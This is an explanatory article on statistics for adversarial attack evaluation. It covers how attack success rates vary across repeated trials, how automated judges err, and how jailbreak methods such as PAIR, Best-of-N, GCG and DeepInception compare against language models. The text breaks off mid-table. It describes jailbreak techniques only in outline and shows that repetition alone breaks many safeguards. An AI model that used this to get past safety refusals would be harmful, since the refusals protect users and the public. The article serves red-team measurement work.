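# Reporting the distribution of adversarial attack success across repeated trials

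## What an attack success rate averages over

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it do something its developers meant to prevent, such as mislabel a photograph or comply with a request it should refuse. The usual measure of how well an attack works is its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attempts that succeed across a set of test cases. Researchers use ASR to rank attacks and compare AI models, and developers use it to check whether a new safeguard has helped. But ASR averages over test cases, some of which are much easier to break than others, and over runs that can end differently on the same test case because chance usually plays a part in both the attack and the system. Two systems with the same ASR can therefore carry quite different risks, which is the reason to repeat trials and report how the successes are distributed.

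### The parts of an attack experiment

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) gives a harmless example from image classification. A neural network names what is in a photograph. It correctly labels a picture of an arctic wolf, but labels it a shower curtain after an attack program makes small changes to the pixels. The network is the *target*, the system under attack, and the wolf picture is one *test case*. A *query* is one submission of an altered picture to the network, which returns an answer. A *trial* is a complete run of the attack on one test case, from the first query until the attack succeeds or gives up, and it may take one query or many thousands. The *judge* is whatever determines whether the trial succeeded. Here it can be a simple rule that checks whether the new label differs from the correct one.

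For language models, *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes an online game in which players send messages to a chatbot to try to extract the password it guards. One password behind one set of defences can serve as a test case, each message is a query, and a player's session is a trial. The judge is again automatic, since the game checks whether the player got the password. The difference between a query and a trial matters here because Pfister and colleagues measure security by the share of attackers who never succeed in their session, which equals one minus the usual ASR only when every session consists of a single message.

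Both are *black-box attacks*, in which the attacker sees the target's outputs but not its internal parameters. In *SoK*, a survey of such attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) contrast them with white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model's internals. They also separate targets by whether a query returns only the winning label, scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for every label. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *query access* as any ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generated content. Real attackers can make only a limited number of queries, so in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) gave the attacker a *query budget*, the largest number of queries allowed per test case. They calculated that a million queries to one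 commercial image-labelling service would cost about $2,400.

### The table behind the percentage

Suppose a tester runs five trials on each of five test cases and writes 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With made-up numbers, the record might look like this:

| Test case | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
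| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Ten of the 25 trials succeeded, so the *mean ASR*, which averages over the whole table, is 40%. The row averages keep more detail. Each one estimates the *per-case success rate*, written p, which is the probability that a single trial on that test case succeeds (five trials give only a rough estimate). The distribution of p over the test cases is the *case histogram*, and in this example it has one case at 0, one at 0.2, two at 0.4 and one at 1. A tester can also count the rows with at least one success. Here that is four of the five rows, which gives an estimate of 80% for *ASR@5*, the expected share of test cases on which at least one of five trials succeeds.

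If A and B instead broke on every trial and the other three cases never did, the mean ASR would still be 40%, but the share of cases with any success would drop from 80% to 40%, and further trials would not raise it. A developer would probably respond differently to the two results. Here there are two specific vulnerabilities to fix, while in the original table most of the test cases will break if an attacker keeps trying.

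### From one trial to k trials

The link between p and repeated trials takes three steps. A single trial on a given test case fails with probability 1−p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no influence on the next, the probability that all k of them fail is (1−p) multiplied by itself k times. The only alternative to k failures is at least one success, so:

P(at least one success in k trials) = 1 − (1−p)^k

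Under this formula, even a small p gives a high chance of success over many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 0.01. The chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400, although the last attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

ASR@k is the average of this quantity over all n test cases, where p_i is the success rate of case i:

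ASR@k = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1−p_i)^k]

With k = 1, ASR@k equals the mean ASR. For larger k, Nguyen and colleagues note that applying the formula to the average p does not generally give the average over requests. Putting the 40% from the example into the formula gives 92% for five trials, which is correct if every test case has p = 0.4. But if two cases always break and three never do, the true ASR@5 is 40%.

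Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition on 50 harmful requests in their original wording, using Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. With one response per request, a language model acting as judge classified none as successful. With 100 responses per request, it classified at least one as successful for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the share at about 42%. Results from a model this old are little evidence of attack success rates on current models, but the increase from 0% to 50% came from repetition alone.

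The formula assumes that trials are independent. Many attacks violate this assumption within a run because they revise the next message based on the target's last reply. For those attacks, the formula applies to whole runs, each started afresh, but not to successive queries within a run.

### Several quantities under one name

A paper that reports "ASR" may mean any of several things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, think the name itself misleads, because it suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed, whereas published rates usually give the fraction of attack goals achieved. Everything then depends on the rule that turns several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. The made-up table yields 20%, 40% or 80% according to the rule, and the five columns may stand for five repeats of one attack or for five different settings of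 it:

| What the tester counts | Rate in the example |
|---|---|
| One trial per test case | 40% |
| Test cases with at least one success in five trials | 80% |
| Test cases with five successes in five trials | 20% |
| Columns as settings: the best single setting | 40% |
| Columns as settings: test cases broken by at least one setting | 80% |

Similar notation can stand for different success rates. In *SEMA-Auto* (2026), on multi-turn attacks, ASR without a suffix means one attempt per request, and ASR@N means any success in N attempts. An attempt in this setting is normally a whole conversation, but a tester can also count each turn as an attempt, which changes what N means. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses ASR(k) for nearly the opposite of ASR@k, because a prompt counts only if all k repeated evaluations return a verdict of success. For a prompt with p = 0.9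 and ten independent evaluations, the any-success rule gives practically 100% and the all-successes rule gives 35%.

The choice between the best setting overall and the best setting for each case can matter just as much. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two test cases and two attacks. The first attack breaks only the first case, and the second attack breaks only the second. Each attack scores 50%, so the highest success rate in a table of attacks is 50%, yet an attacker who can try both breaks both cases. With n cases and n attacks, each of which breaks a different case, the best single attack scores 1/n and the combination scores 100%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related criticism about variants of a single attack on language models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper uses "Top-1" to mean success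 with at least one variant per request, while another uses it to mean the score of the one variant that does best across all requests.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask when a difference between two success rates supports the claim that one attack is better or one system safer. In their hypothetical example, a team tests a new attack and an existing one on the same system and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. These rates are only evidence that the new attack is superior, because that claim extends beyond the requests the team tested. Clinical trials rely on the same kind of inference. If 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one survive for three years, doctors infer something about future patients. They would reject that inference if the trial had followed one group for three years and the other for two, and enrolling more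 patients would not fix the problem.

The group derives two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. To establish it, a tester has to state what counts as success, what population of requests the test cases represent, and what resources the attacker has. *Measurement validity* requires that the reported rate measure that quantity. A judge that errs more often on one system's responses than on another's can undermine validity, as can poor test cases. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten "harmful" prompts on political activities in a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks (attacks that try to get a language model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). They concluded that complying would clearly violate the developer's policy for one prompt, while seven were borderline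 and two were plainly acceptable.

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. The paper reported 89% success against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. For the 89% figure, the model generated eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. GCG got one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts.

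Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. The one-response rate stayed near 20% except where sampling was most random, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as sampling became more random. This happened because p fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others, and with 49 attempts a small p is often enough to produce at least one success. In another test, they sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for asking once and 88% for its strongest jailbreak, which had about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage over plain asking probably came from the number of attempts.

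Best-of-k can still be a good measure, since a real attacker can usually try again, and a rate over 392 attempts may be closer to the actual threat than a rate over one. But comparing the two rates directly is a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG 392 attempts, drawn from the intermediate strings of its search. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some attacks also call auxiliary models, so even equal numbers of responses do not guarantee equal effort. Testers often cannot correct a mismatch afterwards because papers seldom include the outcome of every attempt.

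### Which cases, how reliably, after how many queries

Even if two rates meet both conditions, each is still an average, so a reader cannot tell from it which test cases break, how reliably, or after how many queries.

Suya and colleagues complained in 2023 that evaluations of black-box attacks typically ignored how success varies across examples. This omission hides a defence's weakest points. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes that readers can learn nothing from a robust accuracy of 90% about the images that are easiest to attack. Results for individual images can also expose a faulty test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends checking that there are very few images on which an attack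 that uses the model's gradients fails and an attack without them succeeds. The two attacks' average success rates could look normal even if there were dozens of such images.

Monteuuis and colleagues object that a prompt that works once in ten attempts can score the same on a single-attempt test as one that works every time. The difference matters to an attacker who wants to reuse the prompt and to a developer who has to reproduce the failure before fixing it. A mean ASR of 10% can occur because every case breaks one time in ten or because one case in ten breaks every time.

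The standard rate counts a success the same whether it took one query or the entire budget, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes. In the 2018 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, an attack with access to the classifier's scores succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, and a version with access only to the winning label succeeded on 90% of 100 images. The median number of queries, however, was 11,550 for the first and 2.7 million for the second. The query budget can also determine which attack looks stronger. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that has a second language model search for better prompts with one that resamples random variations of the request. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the search had a higher success rate after five queries per request (60.5% versus 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% versus 96.0%).

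## Where the variation between trials comes from: the attack, the target and the judge

The per-case success rate p is a probability because repeating a trial with the same settings can give a different result. The attack program may make random choices while it builds its input, the target may give a different answer to the same input, and the judge may return a different verdict on the same answer. A tester has to decide which of these three stages a repeat must rerun to count as a new trial.

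### What a repeat has to redraw

Many attacks use randomness by design. Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of a request until one succeeds, so each run produces different copies. PAIR has a second language model propose and revise the prompt, and that model also samples its text. Others, such as DeepInception, use no randomness. DeepInception puts the request inside a fixed fictional scenario, so the prompt is the same every time and any variation between trials has to come from the target or the judge.

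Suppose half of an attack's runs on one test case produce a prompt that always works, and the other half produce one that never works. The attack's success rate on this case is then 50%. A tester who runs the attack once and sends the finished prompt 100 times will measure either 0% or 100%, and sending it another thousand times will not change the result. Running the attack 100 times and sending each finished prompt once would give a figure close to 50%.

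The same point holds for all three stages. Let A be the number of attack runs on a test case, R the number of answers to each finished prompt and J the number of verdicts on each answer. If the stages contribute variances V_attack, V_target and V_judge, the variance of the estimated success rate is:

V_attack/A + V_target/(A×R) + V_judge/(A×R×J)

Extra verdicts shrink only the judge's term. Extra answers shrink the target's term and the judge's, and extra attack runs shrink everything. Complete fresh runs are therefore the safe choice for a claim about an attack method, but some questions require holding a stage fixed:

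| Question | Redraw in each repeat | Hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the attack method succeed on this test case? | Attack's choices, target's answer, verdict | Test case and settings |
| How often does one finished prompt work again? | Target's answer, verdict | Prompt |
| How consistent is the judge? | Verdict | Answer |

Reusing a finished prompt also creates a selection problem. Suppose a search tries up to 100 candidate prompts, each with a 1% chance of success, and stops at the first one that works. The search succeeds about 63% of the time, but the prompt it returns still has only a 1% chance of working again. The successful answer counts toward the search's success rate, but a tester measuring the prompt's own reliability has to exclude that answer and sample new ones.

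### Sampled answers, and repeats that are not separate trials

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The *temperature* setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the draw depends on a *seed*, a starting number from which the software computes its sequence of random numbers.

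A hundred queries can amount to a single trial if the prompt is identical each time and either the seed is fixed or the temperature is 0. The target then gives essentially the same answer 100 times, and a reported ASR@100 is really ASR@1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that this had happened in their own experiment. To detect it, they recommend counting the distinct responses per test case, taking the median and dividing it by the number of trials. A low ratio calls for a closer look but does not prove a mistake, since a model may give the same short refusal in separate draws. Using a different seed for each trial keeps the trials separate, and recording the seeds lets others reproduce them.

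In practice, temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts when it answered one harmless prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

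The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers can depend slightly on the order in which it adds them. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the order of the additions changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The difference usually has no effect. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two best tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can determine which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. When Thinking Machines replaced the routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. Generation was slower with these versions, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model.

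The size of this effect differs between models. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku and 58.5% for Sonnet. An attacker could benefit from variation between responses to the same prompt, but it is a poor basis for repeated trials because it depends on other customers' traffic, which the tester cannot control.

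In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often the outcome of a harmful request changes as well as the text. He sent 876 requests in their plain wording to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed across the five seeds for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of the five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These agreement rates are slightly raised because the single answer is one of the five.

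Going by these figures, one answer at temperature 0 is nearly enough for a stable measurement, but that measurement can miss failures that occur at the temperature people actually use. Nguyen and colleagues accept tests at temperature 0 as a control but advise against relying on them alone when the deployed system samples its answers.

### How much variation the judge adds

Larsen's flips at temperature 0 could come from changes in the answer or in the judge's verdict. To separate the two, Larsen looked for requests on which all five answers were exactly the same. Any disagreement among those labels can only come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. The judge gave mixed labels on one of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and on nine of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5 7B.

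The judge therefore caused at least nine of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0, and the true number could be much higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would produce mixed labels on about 51 of them even if the target's answers never changed. This estimate is rough because requests that draw identical answers are probably not typical, but it shows that a tester cannot assume that flips at temperature 0 come from the target.

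Estimates of judge noise from other tasks vary widely. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature 0. Two verdicts on the same pair disagreed 6.4% of the time on average, and all the disagreement came from ten of the 50 items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges at temperature 1 and found average flip rates near 14%. Many items again had a rate of zero, and a few were close to 50%. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Redrawing the verdicts moved each of that study's main rates by less than one percentage point.

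When a judge is re-run on the same answer, its verdict usually changes only if the answer is borderline. The overall rate may therefore have little noise even when verdicts on some test cases are close to a coin toss, which matters for anyone who reports results case by case. This pattern also suggests that a testing budget is often better spent on sampling new answers than on re-judging existing ones. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which concerns ordinary office documents, not attacks, resampling the answer contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as re-running the judges. That estimate is based on three answers per model, and with a noisier judge the judging could contribute more variance than the resampling.

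### Success in any trial and success in every trial

An any-of-k rule counts the attack as successful if at least one of k trials succeeds. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this has probability 1 − (1−p)^k. An all-of-k rule requires every trial to succeed, which has probability p^k under the same assumptions.

With ten trials, the two rules give very different results:

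| p | Any of ten | All of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 95% | practically 100% | 59.9% |

The any-of-k rule fits an attacker who can easily try again and can recognise a success, such as someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions or one leaked password. The all-of-k rule fits an attack that has to work every time, such as a prompt sold to people who will not experiment with it, or one built into an automated fraud that fails at the first refusal. Both measures are legitimate, but a low all-of-k rate does not show that a model can resist persistent attackers. If a prompt works half the time, ten attempts will almost never all succeed, but at least one of them almost always will.

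*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, compares the any-of-k and all-of-k rules under the names pass@k and pass^k. It added the all-of-k rule because a service agent has to handle the same task correctly for every customer. In security, the defence is what has to succeed every time. The chance that a safeguard holds in all k trials is (1−p)^k, which is one minus the attacker's any-of-k success rate. Testing whether a defence is reliable therefore means measuring any-of-k attack success.

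*τ-bench* also shows how to estimate both quantities from n recorded trials with c successes. The any-of-k estimate is the share of all groups of k trials that contain at least one success, and the all-of-k estimate is the share that contain only successes. With two successes in five trials and k = 2, seven of the ten pairs contain at least one success and one contains two, so the estimates are 70% and 10%. Putting the observed rate of 40% into the formulas would instead give 64% and 16%. Unlike this shortcut, counting groups gives estimates that are correct on average over many experiments.

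### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues built an all-of-k rule into a metric they call Consistency for Attack Success. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP (which searches a tree of prompts) and Crescendo (which escalates over several turns). They ran each attack with five seeds against five open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and used two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges.

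A prompt counts as a success only if it gets k harmful verdicts in a row. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

The fall of 12 to 24 points probably measures how often the judge disagrees with itself, and gives little information about how often a prompt would work again on the target. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, the success rate with ten verdicts equalled the rate with one in every combination. If the target had written a new answer for each verdict, at least a few prompts would presumably have failed on a later answer, so the judge was probably labelling one stored answer ten times. In their results section, they attribute the decline entirely to the judge, but in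 the abstract they present such falls as what happens when a prompt has to succeed on more than one attempt.

The paper's argument that requiring ten unanimous verdicts corrects an upward bias in single verdicts is also doubtful. Requiring unanimity lowers the measured success rate for any inconsistent judge, including one whose only errors are missed successes. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time will give ten correct verdicts only about 60% of the time. Averaging the verdicts or taking the majority would reduce the noise without making the criterion stricter.

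The paper contradicts itself on the effect of the judge's temperature. Its introduction claims that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates single-verdict success by up to 54 points, but its results section reports a fall of 15 to 54 points. The largest fall is for Crescendo, from 86% to 32% when ten harmful verdicts are required. The reported figures support the results section. A fall is also expected, because a judge at temperature 0 repeats its first verdict, while a judge at temperature 1 gives mixed verdicts on borderline answers.

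The precision of these numbers depends on the size of the test set, which is unclear. The results section mentions ten prompts, but the confidence intervals in an appendix are based on 1,000. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of two, which fits ten prompts with five seeds each, or 50 runs. If so, a fall of 24 percentage points is a difference of 12 runs, spread over at most ten prompts. The direction of the effect is credible because it is the same in every combination, but its size could be quite different on another set of prompts.

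The same caution applies to the other settings in the study. Changing the target's temperature moved success by up to 18 points in no consistent direction. Changing the attack seed usually moved it by no more than 20 points, but moved it by 50 for Best-of-N with the larger judge. The search's acceptance rule had a clearer effect. When the attack needed ten harmful verdicts to accept a prompt, success under the ten-verdict test rose by 12 to 30 points, because the stricter search rejected borderline answers. Two papers' "Best-of-N" results can therefore differ by that much because of their acceptance rules, and readers can't tell if the papers don't disclose them.

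### Eight attacks under three judging procedures

A perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong every time, and the choice of judge can affect results far more than the noise in a judge's verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues also used their 50 harmful requests to test eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B from 2023, and Qwen3 8B), and they judged the answers in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The second uses a classifier fine-tuned on human preferences to score the risk of an answer. The third uses the language model Qwen3-30B to check whether the answer refuses and to rate how specific and convincing it is, following criteria from the StrongREJECT benchmark.

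Four of the attacks show how much the rankings differ. The percentages combine the results for all three targets:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

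Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which explains much of the discrepancy. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal, although it gives the attacker nothing useful. The three procedures cannot be ranked by strictness, because the classifier counts many more translation attempts as successes than Qwen3-30B does, but far fewer fictional scenarios.

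Qwen3-30B gives the most plausible verdicts on translation, but nobody had checked its accuracy in this setting against human labels. It is also not a neutral judge, because it wrote the prompts for PAP, the attack it ranks highest, and guided the search in PAIR. A judge that takes part in an attack may be biased towards the kind of answer it helped to produce, so a different judge should give the final verdict where possible.

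Changing the response budget also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single answer per request. Nguyen and colleagues then cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five answers. The rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16%, and DeepInception's rose to 66%. Part of the fall may come from having fewer starting points rather than fewer answers, since both changed at once.

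In the experiment with 100 plain repeats of each request, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B was 50% according to Qwen3-30B, 80% according to the classifier and 100% according to keyword matching. All three had recorded 0% for a single answer. The 100% means only that at least one of the hundred answers to each request contained no listed refusal phrase, and some of these answers were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

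How the software handled the seed in the repeated run is unclear. Nguyen and colleagues list a fixed seed of 0 among the model settings and state that the repeated run kept the other settings unchanged. A seed fixed at 0 should have produced nearly the same answer 100 times. The jump from 0% to 100% under keyword matching shows that the answers did vary, so the software must have handled the seed differently in the repeated run. A count of distinct answers would have settled this. The 100 answers per request also came from a single experiment, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole procedure, so the study does not show how much the 50% would vary from one run to the next.

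### How judge errors accumulate

Repetition gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels a failed attempt as a success with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k failed trials is:

1 − (1−f)^k

With f = 1%, this comes to 39.5% for 50 trials and 63.4% for 100. A target that never gave a harmful answer could therefore have a reported ASR@100 of about 63%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge instead erred only on one test case in every hundred, but did so every time, the false share would stay at 1% however many trials the tester ran. Real judges fall between these two cases because they err more often on some requests than on others.

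False successes distort results most when real successes are rare. If an attack truly succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 1% of failures, then 100,000 attempts produce about 90 correct flags and 999 false ones. Only about 8% of the flagged answers are real successes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) described the same effect in AI-written programs checked by imperfect tests. The easy tasks were solved within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remained, a program that passed the tests was more likely to be incorrect.

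In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks, including Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request, on four open language models. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered 1,437 of these (22%) harmful, though its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

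Schwinn and colleagues also found that four other judges performed close to chance on a balanced selection of these answers. One judge had already marked every answer in the sample as a success, rightly or wrongly, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. The four judges' accuracy over all answers would be much higher. The result still matters for repeated trials, because it shows how judges perform on the answers that decide an any-of-k result. The design cannot show how many real successes the first judge missed.

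A judge's more common error can be missing real successes. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 answers. The judge marked 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, and the miss rate ranged from 11.4% for cyberattack requests to 33% for biology. But in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which concerns attacks on AI agents, every error that an audit found was a false success. Because judges can err in either direction, a tester has to measure both error rates on answers like those in the test.

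The rule for combining trials determines which of the judge's errors matters. If errors are independent and occur at the leaderboard's rates, the judge misses a single true success 23.6% of the time, but misses three out of three only 1.3% of the time. On a test case where the attack never succeeds, ten trials produce at least one false success 21% of the time, and 100 trials do so 90% of the time. Under the any-of-k rule, more trials therefore make missed successes less important and false ones more important. The effect is reversed under the all-of-k rule, where an attack that works every time would pass a ten-trial test in only 7% of cases.

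Adding more judges may not solve this. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per test case instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are real successes and the errors are independent, one flagged answer gives a 22% chance that the attack really worked on that test case, and five give a 71% chance. The gain will be smaller if the judge repeats its mistake on a request. Having a person read the flagged answers avoids that problem, and when successes are rare, there may be few enough to read.

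## The histogram of success rates across test cases, and when it has two peaks

After running fresh trials on every test case, a tester can plot the case histogram, with the success rate p along the bottom and the number of cases up the side. The histogram is *bimodal* if it has two peaks, here typically one near 0 and one near 1. Its shape determines how much an attacker gains by trying again.

### Three test sets with the same mean

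Take three made-up test sets of 100 cases, each with a mean ASR of 30%:

- In A, every case has p = 0.30.
- In B, 30 cases break on every trial and 70 never break.
- In C, 30 cases have p = 0.93 and 70 have p = 0.03.

One trial per case gives about 30 successes in each set. Repeated trials separate them:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| ASR@10 | 97% | 30% | 48% |
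| ASR@100 | practically 100% | 30% | 97% |

In C, nearly all of the 30 easy cases break within ten trials. Each hard case has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97^10) of breaking within ten trials, so about 18 of them break too. Within 100 trials, each hard case has a 95% chance of breaking.

B and C look almost the same on a coarse histogram because both have a tall bar at the left and a shorter one at the right. But after 100 trials, C is nearly as broken as A. For a persistent attacker, the difference between a case that never breaks and one that breaks in 3% of trials matters far more than any difference between high success rates.

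### Why the mean cannot stand in for the cases

Putting the mean ASR into the formula for k trials gives 97% for ten trials in all three sets, which is right only for A. The error always goes in this direction. Write f(p) = 1 − (1−p)^k for the chance that a case with success rate p breaks within k trials. For k of 2 or more, the second derivative of f is

−k(k−1)(1−p)^(k−2)

which is negative for every p below 1. The curve is therefore concave: it rises steeply at first and then flattens. With ten trials, raising p from 0 to 0.3 adds 97 percentage points to the chance of a break, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 adds fewer than three. Cases above the mean gain little from being easy, while cases below it lose a lot from being hard.

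A concave curve lies on or below each of its tangents. Taking the tangent at the mean μ gives, for every case i:

f(p_i) ≤ f(μ) + f′(μ) × (p_i − μ)

Now average both sides over the cases. The left side becomes ASR@k. On the right, the deviations p_i − μ average to zero, so only f(μ) remains:

ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1−μ)^k

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if every case has the same p.

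The inequality also affects estimates worked backwards from a best-of-k figure. If a paper reports only that a share R of cases broke within k trials, a reader might estimate the success rate of a single trial as 1 − (1−R)^(1/k). When cases differ, this estimate is too low, because R is lower than 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the true mean. The ASR@10 figures for C and B give estimates of 6.4% and 3.5%, although the true mean is 30% in both. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests 100 times each, and half of the requests broke at least once. Working backwards gives 0.7% per answer, which is best read as an estimated floor for the mean.

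Estimating p separately for each case avoids this problem but gives too low a result, because estimates from a few trials scatter around the true p, and averaging a concave function over that scatter lowers its value. For example, a case with p = 0.03 has a 74% chance of no successes in ten trials. Its estimated p is then 0, and the formula gives it zero chance of breaking, however large k is.

### How much the cases differ

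The *intra-case correlation* ρ summarises how unequal the cases are. Suppose a tester picks a case at random and runs one trial. The outcome is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is μ(1−μ), which splits into two parts:

μ(1−μ) = variance of p over the cases + average of p(1−p)

The variance of p comes from differences between cases, and the average of p(1−p) comes from chance within a case. ρ is the share that comes from differences between cases:

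ρ = variance of p / [μ(1−μ)]

All three sets have μ(1−μ) = 0.21. In A the variance of p is zero, so ρ = 0. In B the variance is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, so ρ = 1. In C it is 0.3 × 0.63² + 0.7 × 0.27² = 0.170, so ρ is about 0.81. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same ratio for AI agents on ordinary tasks, to separate task difficulty from the agent's inconsistency.

ρ is also the correlation between two trials on the same case. If a trial on a randomly chosen case succeeds, the chance that a second trial on that case also succeeds is μ + ρ(1−μ). That is 30% in A, 87% in C and 100% in B.

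Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks developers to report ρ or the resulting effective sample size, and finds that almost none do. One of Kaur's examples is the model card for Claude 2 (2023). Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts as failures. The card reports that about half of the model's answers to one of those four were harmful, which places that prompt in the middle of the histogram. It does not give the number of harmful answers for each prompt, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate ρ.

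### The Beta distribution

Testers often describe a case histogram with a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its height at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

where α and β are positive numbers that set the shape. The mean is α/(α+β), and the variance is μ(1−μ)/(α+β+1), so ρ = 1/(α+β+1). Small parameters therefore mean very unequal cases.

| Parameters | Shape of the histogram |
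|---|---|
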